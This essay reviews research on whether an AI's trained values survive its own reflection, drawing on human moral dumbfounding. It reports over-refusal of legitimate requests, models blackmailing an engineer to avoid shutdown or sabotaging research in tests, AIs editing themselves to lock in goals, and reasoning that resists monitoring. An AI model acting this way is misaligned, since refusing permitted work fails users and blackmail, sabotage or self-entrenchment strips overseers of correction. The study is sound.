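Royzman and McHugh disagree about how many people the first step describes, but the argument requires only that it describe some. A harder problem is that people who find no reason may still have one. If a listener's alarm about Julie and Mark comes from everything she has learned about families, her persistence is little evidence about dispositions that have no basis. However, an AI would be in the same position. It could know that it had found no reason, but not that none existed, so it is still fair to compare it with people who have searched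 and found nothing.

The second step is weak because the people in these experiments reflected so little. They answered challenges for a few minutes to an hour, and nobody asked them to decide whether to keep the judgment. Lucassen observes that people readily reconsider small plans, as when they stop fumbling for a light switch and fetch a torch, but are surprisingly bad at reconsidering their highest priorities. Human values may last partly because people seldom examine them. If so, an AI that was better at reconsidering its priorities could lose values that a person would keep.

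However, in the experiments Kara-Yakoubian reports, people who thought about reasons for their choices followed moral norms more closely, so more reflection does not always weaken adherence to a rule.

The strength of the reply also depends on which claim it is answering. One person who reflects, finds no reason for a judgment and keeps it anyway refutes the claim that any reflecting agent must drop such a judgment. But this doesn't refute the claim that an AI *probably* will, just as one heavy smoker living to 95 doesn't refute the claim that smoking usually shortens people's lives. If the claim is only about AIs, no human can be a direct counterexample, so the reply depends entirely on the fourth step.

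### From one session to fifty

The third step, that people keep the judgment, is well supported for a single session. But a capable AI might reflect for the equivalent of many human lifetimes, and a small chance of change in each session could add up.

In the largest study in McHugh and colleagues' *Reasons or Rationalisations*, 379 people first judged that Julie and Mark had done wrong. By the end, 27 of them (about 7%) had stopped condemning the act, with 22 moving to neutral and five deciding it was right. Five other people came to condemn it.

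This table shows how many of the 379 would condemn the act after 50 such sessions, under different assumptions about who can change. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has put people through 50 sessions.

| Assumption | Still condemning, or condemning again |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same 7% chance of moving away in each session, and nobody returns | 2.5% |
| The same, but people who have moved away have a 4% chance of returning in each session | 36% |
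| Half can never be moved, and the other half have a 14% chance in each session | 50% |
| Only the 27 who moved could ever be moved | 93% |

The first figure is the chance of staying in one session, 352 out of 379, raised to the 50th power. The 4% in the second row is the share of people who did not condemn the act at first but did by the end, five out of 123. Every row matches the observed rate at which people moved away in the first session, yet the results range from almost total loss of the judgment to almost total persistence.

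The result also depends on the starting rate. In a smaller study in the same article, 12 of the 79 people who condemned the act (about 15%) moved away from that view. At that rate, under the assumption in the first row, fewer than one person in a thousand would still condemn the act after 50 sessions. The data also include many people who thought they had a good reason, so neither rate is specific to dumbfounded people.

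For an AI, much depends on whether its sessions are independent. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) reports that language models that repeatedly evaluate their own answers without outside information mostly rephrase their earlier conclusions. Fifty rounds of this might add little to the first. But a widely used AI also has an enormous number of separate conversations, in which different people give it different arguments and facts. Each conversation could be a new chance to change its mind.

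Whether those chances add up depends on memory. If an AI forgets each conversation, a conclusion it reaches in one has no effect on the next. Herd points out that if it can store its conclusions, changing its goals once might be enough. An AI that recorded its decision to discard a disposition and never reopened the question would resemble the people in the first row, who cannot return.

### What keeps a disposition in place

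People's moral judgments have supports that an AI may lack. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that large language models have no equivalent of biological drives, values and feelings. If disgust is what keeps people condemning Julie and Mark after their arguments fail, an AI without disgust might stop condemning them. People also have to live among others who share their taboos, and would face disapproval if they openly defended incest.

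Herd similarly argues that we expect a kind ten-year-old to be a kind twenty-year-old because the brain mechanisms behind empathy and the enjoyment of approval will still be working after ten more years of learning. A language model has no such mechanisms, so he thinks it is freer to reason its way to a new interpretation of its goals. He suggests that a better comparison may be a brilliant and highly unusual child raised in a cult, whose values at four may not last until twenty.

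But emotion is only one explanation of human persistence. A person may also keep a judgment because of a rule they have never put into words or a habit of classifying acts, and a neural network could acquire either without feeling anything. A network's dispositions are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Today's language models do not change their weights during an ordinary conversation, so a model that argues itself out of a disposition may show it again in the next conversation. Developers can also reinforce a disposition through further training, much as other people's disapproval reinforces a taboo.

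Language models may even have learned persistence from people. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, today's models produce a given output almost entirely because humans would produce it in similar circumstances. Human writing describes many people who stand by convictions they can't fully defend, and a model might do the same. But it also contains Singer's argument that people should give up intuitions whose origins discredit them, and it is unclear which a model would follow when reflecting on itself. The essay also argues that future AIs will act much more from explicit plans. If so, AIs will resemble humans less as they become better able to revise themselves.

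Training on human moral writing also makes an AI more likely to find at least one reason for its disposition. The students in Virginia had to invent their arguments on the spot, but an AI trained on centuries of moral philosophy could probably produce several arguments for leaving private messages alone. These might protect the disposition, as prepared arguments protected people's belief in equality in Bernard and colleagues' experiment. The arguments might also have nothing to do with how the AI acquired the disposition, and an AI that noticed this could decide to ignore them.

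### The power to edit oneself

A person who decides that their disgust is misplaced usually goes on feeling it. The philosopher Peter Suber observed in 2002 that people can alter the deep structure of their minds with drugs and surgery, but not very precisely. Some human dispositions may therefore last because people have no way to remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that today's AIs cannot remake themselves at will either, but they expect future AIs to be able to. Such an AI could permanently change itself based on a conclusion it reached in one afternoon.

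An AI that can edit itself still needs a motive to do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI's incentives to improve itself are more complicated than the classic arguments assume. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among the models' stated values. The study measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior.

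An AI could also use this power to protect a disposition. Herd argues that an AI that realises its goals might change has a reason to decide which ones matter most and make sure its future self keeps them. Claude Opus 4.1 raised this idea unprompted in a test session he ran. Herd once hoped that AIs would secure good goals this way. He now thinks this is unlikely to happen by default, because an AI has to examine its goals before making them permanent, and that examination could change them.

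### Whether a disposition influences its own revision

When an AI considers removing a disposition, the disposition may affect the decision. Shard theory, which Alex Turner and others developed, is built around this possibility. In this theory, training gives an AI many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active in certain situations and favours certain outcomes. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) imagines an AI that training has led to care about diamonds. If this AI considers removing its interest in diamonds, it will foresee a future with fewer diamonds and count that against the plan. It does not need a reason for caring about diamonds, because it already cares about them when it decides.

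This argument protects some dispositions much better than others. Suppose an AI assistant is reluctant to read private messages, and the reluctance is active whenever the assistant thinks about what might happen to such messages. If it considered rewriting itself to remove the reluctance, it would foresee reading private messages in future and would be less inclined to go ahead. But if the reluctance is active only when there are messages in front of the assistant, it will be absent while the assistant thinks about its own design, and nothing would then count against removing it.

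Dumbfounding experiments test only dispositions that are active at the time. Participants consider whether to change their verdict just after hearing the story of Julie and Mark's incest, while they are still reacting to it. Nobody has asked people who weren't already thinking about incest whether they would like to stop condemning it. Human persistence is therefore better evidence about an AI's broad concerns than about habits that only particular situations trigger.

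Soares, in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, objects that training may produce a collection of interests in glittering things, stones cut in particular ways and being near diamonds, instead of an interest in diamonds. He thinks Turner, in his account of reflection, says almost nothing about how the AI would settle the conflicts among these interests, beyond the fact that it will be able to tell it has them. A reply in the same discussion suggests that these interests could exist alongside one in diamonds, and that fairly simple changes to training might solve the problem.

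Turner does not expect any one value to displace all the others, and thinks it would be "extremely hard and anti-natural" to build an agent that settles, on reflection, into maximising a single quantity such as diamonds. Shard theory therefore makes it plausible that some of an AI's trained values would survive reflection, perhaps in a compromise with others, but it doesn't predict which ones, and an AI could protect unwanted values in the same way as good ones.

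A disposition may also be more likely to persist if the AI regards it as part of itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained models to identify with a particular attribute, such as their goals or preferences, and found them more likely to resist losing that attribute but not others. This is a little like the finding that the Argentine voters noticed altered answers most readily on issues central to their own side.

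Other writers also expect dispositions to persist, but their arguments do not rely on this kind of self-protection. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* predicts that the motivations and quirks which developers reinforce in training "are mostly going to persist" even in a superintelligent AI. According to the essay, there is no moment at which a model would realise that it had become superintelligent and start afresh. The essay presents this persistence partly as a warning, because developers may have reinforced some of those quirks by mistake.

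Some argue the reverse of Soares's prediction, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* reviews both positions and traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much AIs will act on their own and how closely people will supervise them. Its author is mostly pessimistic, but the review suggests that whether a disposition lasts may depend as much on how people use and oversee an AI as on what the AI concludes about itself.

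### When reasoning does not control behaviour

Both the dissolution claim and the reply to it assume that an AI acts on what it concludes. The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) casts doubt on this assumption in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, where he argues that current training methods reinforce "shallow behavioral dispositions" without giving models a capacity to reason about norms. He calls the dispositions shallow partly because training hides unwanted abilities without removing them, so a small amount of further training can bring those abilities back, even when the new examples are harmless. The dispositions are also shallow because models learn them from particular kinds of request and may not apply them to unfamiliar ones.

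Millière contrasts how humans and ordinary language models handle conflicts between norms. An employee whose colleague urgently asks for access to a secure system wants both to help and to protect the system. If she has time, she can consider the consequences of each choice, look for another way to help and then override her first reaction. Millière thinks that when an ordinary language model's dispositions conflict, the outcome depends on which one the wording of the request activates more strongly.

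On this view, an AI might lose a disposition without reflecting on it, because someone phrased a request differently. That is a reason to doubt that trained dispositions will last, whether or not the AI can justify them. Millière also mentions moral dumbfounding as a sign that people's intuitions can be persistent too and that people often struggle to override them. He sees this persistence, which the human counterargument relies on, as a limit on the ability that usually makes people more robust than language models.

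Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Millière found that this did not solve the problem in models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1. Their reasoning sometimes included a concern that had little effect on the answer. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models' responses matched their stated values less well when the models reasoned step by step first.

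An AI that discovers one of its dispositions has no purpose can act on that discovery only if its reasoning controls its behaviour. Without that control, the assistant might write a convincing argument for reading the user's notes and still leave them unopened. As an AI's reasoning gains more control over its behaviour, its dispositions will depend more on what it concludes about them.

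## What language models do when the reasons for a refusal or value are defeated

When a language model refuses a request, it usually gives a reason, and researchers can write the request so that the usual reasons don't apply. A model that still refuses looks a little like a student who keeps condemning Julie and Mark after conceding that they used contraception. The experiments closest to Haidt's interview each reproduce only part of it. In most, researchers examine a single reply. In a few, they continue the conversation for several turns, and in others they train the model further and then test what has changed.

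### Refusals to help break a bad rule

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models also refuse to help people evade rules that don't deserve obedience. They used 1,290 invented requests. In about 1,080 of them, the rule was what the researchers call "defeated", meaning that the body that imposed it had no authority to do so, the rule was unjust or absurd, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to be an exception. One user, for example, is a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The other requests were controls, in which the rule was fair and a good assistant should refuse to help evade it.

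A language model wrote the requests. Automated checks removed cases in which a politically moderate person would not immediately see the injustice, and cases in which the user's method, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to refuse.

The study appeared in April 2026 and covered 18 configurations of models from seven families: Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4, Qwen 3.5, GLM 5 and Nemotron 3. A configuration is a model of a particular size, with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Each configuration replied once to each request.

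GPT-5.4 then classified each reply without being told which model had written it. It labeled the reply as giving help the user could act on, refusing outright, or deflecting by offering sympathy or suggesting a legal complaint. Deflections counted as refusals. GPT-5.4 also labeled whether the reply engaged with the reason against the rule. Two people checked 200 of these judgments. They agreed with GPT-5.4 almost perfectly about whether a reply had helped, but found that it too often labeled replies as engaging with the reason.

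The models refused 75.4% of the requests about defeated rules and 95.8% of the controls. Whether a rule deserved obedience therefore made some difference, but the models usually refused either way. The table breaks down the replies about defeated rules. Pattison and colleagues report the totals and say that 56.5% of the refusals engaged with the reason against the rule. The other figures are calculated from these.

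| | Helped | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the reason against the rule | 14.9% | 42.6% | 57.5% |
| Did not engage with it | 9.7% | 32.8% | 42.5% |
| Total | 24.6% | 75.4% | 100% |

Replies that engaged with the reason helped the user 26% of the time, compared with 23% for other replies. Overall, discussing what was wrong with a rule had little connection with helping the user. However, these figures combine very different models, so the connection could be stronger within one model.

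Reasoning before answering made no difference for GPT-5.4, which helped with 9.7% of the defeated-rule requests with reasoning and 9.9% without it. Grok 4 helped most often, with 58% of these requests, but it also helped users evade a third of the fair rules. It was more permissive in general and no better at telling good rules from bad ones.

In 42.6% of replies, the model discussed an objection to the rule and then declined to help. This is the closest thing to dumbfounding in these results, but a dumbfounded person concedes that their reasons have failed, and the judge did not check for a concession. The judge counted a reply as engaging if the model treated whether the rule should be obeyed as an open question, even if the model went on to defend the rule.

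The models may also have had other reasons to refuse, much as Royzman's students had reasons that Haidt's interview missed. According to an automated check, 57.4% of the requests about defeated rules asked for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to break into computer systems. This danger does not explain all the refusals, because the models still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests. But the judge also found that about 70% of all the replies that gave no help mentioned a harm unrelated to the rule's authority, such as legal trouble for the user or a risk to someone's privacy. Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high, but if it is even roughly right, most of the refusals came with a reason that the story had not removed.

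A refusal can also serve a purpose not stated in the reply. The model cannot check the user's account of the rule, and somebody who wanted to evade a fair rule could give the same account. A developer might reasonably prefer a model that refuses too often to one that accepts every such account.

The study measures how often models refuse in their first reply. Nobody replied to tell the models that their reasons had failed or to ask them to reconsider, so models that often refuse at first might still comply after a little questioning.

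### Condemning an act and helping with it

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports how three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, judged the harmless-taboo scenarios. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do and were less inclined to favor stopping them. Their ratings of how wrong an act was depended on how bothersome they rated it, not on how harmful. Haidt, Koller and Dias found the same pattern in people in 1993.

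This finding weakens the suggestion that an AI without disgust would not share people's taboos. The models probably learned the pattern from human writing, which expresses much revulsion at incest but contains few arguments about it. A model could learn from such writing that people call incest wrong and that it upsets them, so its ratings of wrongness and upset would match even if it felt nothing. But the finding concerns the models' first verdicts and doesn't show how they would respond to counterarguments.

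In a second study, GPT-5 acted as an agent that could carry out tasks for a user. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often complied when the user directly asked for help with them. In a control case where the user's purpose was openly malicious, it refused every time.

Pattison and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their models often refused to act even after discussing what was wrong with the rule, whereas GPT-5 helped with acts it had called wrong. The difference may come from training. Developers work hard to stop models from helping with harm and lawbreaking, but have less reason to do so for acts that are merely offensive.

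GPT-5 was not necessarily inconsistent. A vegetarian waiter may think it wrong to eat meat and still serve a steak, because what customers eat is up to them. Even so, a model's stated verdict on a taboo act seems to be a poor guide to its behaviour. If GPT-5 kept condemning the act through an hour of questioning, we would still not know whether it would help somebody do it.

### Whether stated reasons match choices

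In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues examined how well models' moral reasoning fits their choices. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, gave more than 600 replies to six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma and a trolley problem.

The researchers had other language models sort the replies into Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. At the lowest stage people appeal to punishment, at the fourth to law and social order, and at the highest to universal principles. About half of human reasoning falls at the fourth stage and about a fifth at the top two, whereas 86% of the models' replies were at the top two. The models' reasoning stayed at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma.

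Most models chose actions that broadly matched the stage of their reasoning. The overall association was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. But some argued from high principles and then chose actions the researchers considered typical of a lower stage. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which the researchers call "moral ventriloquism".

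The mismatch between reasoning and action is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, not what they decide. A person at any stage might say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't, so it is unclear what makes an action typical of a lower stage. The researchers did not check the automated scores against human ones, and the scoring models, which had similar training, may simply give higher scores to this style of writing.

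Evidence that does not depend on Kohlberg also suggests that models' reasons come partly after the fact. MINT Lab's review *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study in which models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained their choice afterward. If a model's reasons depend on when it gives them, at least some of those reasons probably did not produce the choice, which is also what intuitionists say about people's reasons.

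Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may therefore write that it has no reason even though it used one that does not appear in its text.

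### When the conversation continues

In most of these experiments, nobody challenges the model's answer. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (June 2026), Tennant, Henke and colleagues simulated 48,000 conversations of up to five turns with four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro). In each conversation, a scripted user described one of 200 dilemmas, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. Half the dilemmas came from everyday life, and the rest were about what an AI agent should do. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), and its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

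In some conversations, the user also raised a new difficulty with the model's advice, much as Haidt's interviewer challenged each answer. For example, after a model advised a hotel guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, the guest might reply that they had no wifi and were leaving in two hours. In the everyday dilemmas, all four models shifted their advice in response to these difficulties, by up to 0.66 points, but did not shift it when the user talked about the weather instead.

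So models do give up advice when they hear a good reason against it, but they don't necessarily give up the value behind it. The guest's lack of wifi makes it harder to expose the resort, but it doesn't show that exposing wrongdoing is unimportant, and the model may advise the next guest exactly as before. The researchers acknowledge that their new considerations often mixed facts with values in this way.

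Claude shifted least. In the dilemmas about AI agents, it moved by only 0.15 points on average when the new consideration favoured the action, although it still responded to considerations against acting. Its disposition against risky actions by AI agents may be too firm for a single new reason to overcome, or it may just favour inaction. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that several language models, including Claude, consistently prefer inaction in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes". The new reasons for acting may also have been less persuasive than the new reasons against it, but Tennant and colleagues did not measure how persuasive the reasons were.

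The models also responded to things that should not matter. When the user began by saying what they thought was right, GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models moved slightly towards that view, by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude showed no significant shift. The order of the two original reasons mattered more. Reversing it made the models switch between recommending the action and advising against it in 13% to 22% of cases, mostly towards whichever reason came last. Giving the reasons over two turns instead of one changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases.

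Professional philosophers are also susceptible to order effects, so these effects are not unique to models. The researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a small change could often reverse the answer. They also ran each version of a conversation only once, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. But models are sensitive to even smaller changes. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes an experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars in which labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change a model's choice.

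This makes it hard to tell whether a model that changes its position has reflected on the user's argument or just followed the latest message or the user's wishes. A dumbfounding interview with a model would therefore need comparison conversations in which the interviewer pushes just as hard but gives bad reasons.

Miller, Meservy and Hart (2026), in *Beyond Overt Harm*, tested whether refusals last beyond the first reply. They asked eight leading models to help justify questionable decisions at work, with 1,200 two-turn tests for each model. A model that refused the first request did not always refuse the second, and models were especially likely to comply with some requests framed in moral language. The requests used excuses based on sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza's 1957 theory of how offenders justify what they do. One excuse on their original list is that nobody got hurt,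 which is also the main argument Haidt's interviewer made in defence of Julie and Mark.

Giving way was a failure here because the decisions were questionable, whereas in Pattison and colleagues' study the failure was to keep refusing. An ideal model would hold firm against a bad excuse and yield to a good reason, so we cannot judge how well a model reasons by counting how often it persists.

### Training on reasons and training on behaviour

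Unlike a conversation, further training changes a model's weights, so it shows more directly how a lasting disposition forms. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues asked whether a model learns good behaviour better from examples alone or from examples with reasons. They used older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers measured unethical behaviour by placing the models in fictional situations designed to elicit it. In one, a model reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The others gave it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. The table shows how often it did so after training on different material. The amount of material is given in tokens,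 the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

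Every example in the second row showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test, but training on them produced only a small improvement. Adding the AI's reasons helped much more. The advice in the last row worked as well as the largest set of explained examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the material, even though the AI in those conversations was only helping someone else with a dilemma. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training directly on test-like situations raised the test scores without a comparable improvement elsewhere, so developers who train this way risk mistaking a good score for a better model.

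However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons. To get replies with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. These instructions could also have improved the replies in other ways. In a final step, Claude rewrote each reply in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of 1%. The unrevised replies were also advice about ethical dilemmas and presumably gave reasons, so including reasons does not seem to be enough. The content or quality of the reasons may matter.

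The reasons in this training were the explanations the AI gave to users. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the separate reasoning that newer models write before they answer, so the study does not show that private reasoning led the trained model to behave better.

Training models on both documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. But the trained models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This suggests that a model can learn a description of its values without fully adopting them.

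In another experiment, from May 2026, Anthropic taught models different explanations for the same behaviour. The researchers first trained each model on documents that set out one of two sets of values, then trained both groups on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model's political opinions and its preferences in unrelated areas such as art and transport then followed the values in its own documents. Two models can therefore learn from the same examples and develop different dispositions, depending on the reasons they have learned, and observing their behaviour in familiar cases would not reveal the difference.

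Researchers disagree about how long such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful answers on practice tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in closely related tests, but that this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI did about as well as those trained on documents about misaligned AI.

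The two results may be compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' later training aimed to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's later training targeted reasoning. The documents also differed, and Anthropic's were meant to explain a particular set of values. If the purpose of the later training explains the different results, a model could lose a disposition because new training pushed its behavior in another direction, without any reasoning about whether to keep it.

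Broader evidence on how well alignment training carries over to new situations is also mixed. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training to fix ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Fixing a problem that existing tests measure well may be easier than giving a model a character that holds up in every context.

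Developers are nevertheless moving towards teaching models the reasons behind their principles. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, uses five values to reorganise the company's description of how its models should behave, so that models can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI is also exploring ways to train models to understand why its principles matter.

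Teaching a model the reasons for a value might make it harder or easier for a user to argue the model out of that value. Thinking of arguments for equality helped people resist an attack on it, and reasons might protect a model's values in the same way. But a model that refuses to blackmail people only because blackmail hurts them might agree to do it once a user convinces it that nobody will be hurt, just as Cassie should accept the tuna if dolphins are her only concern. Kutasov and colleagues did not try to rebut the reasons they had taught, so we don't know whether their models would have given up their values or kept them, like the students who went on condemning Julie and Mark.
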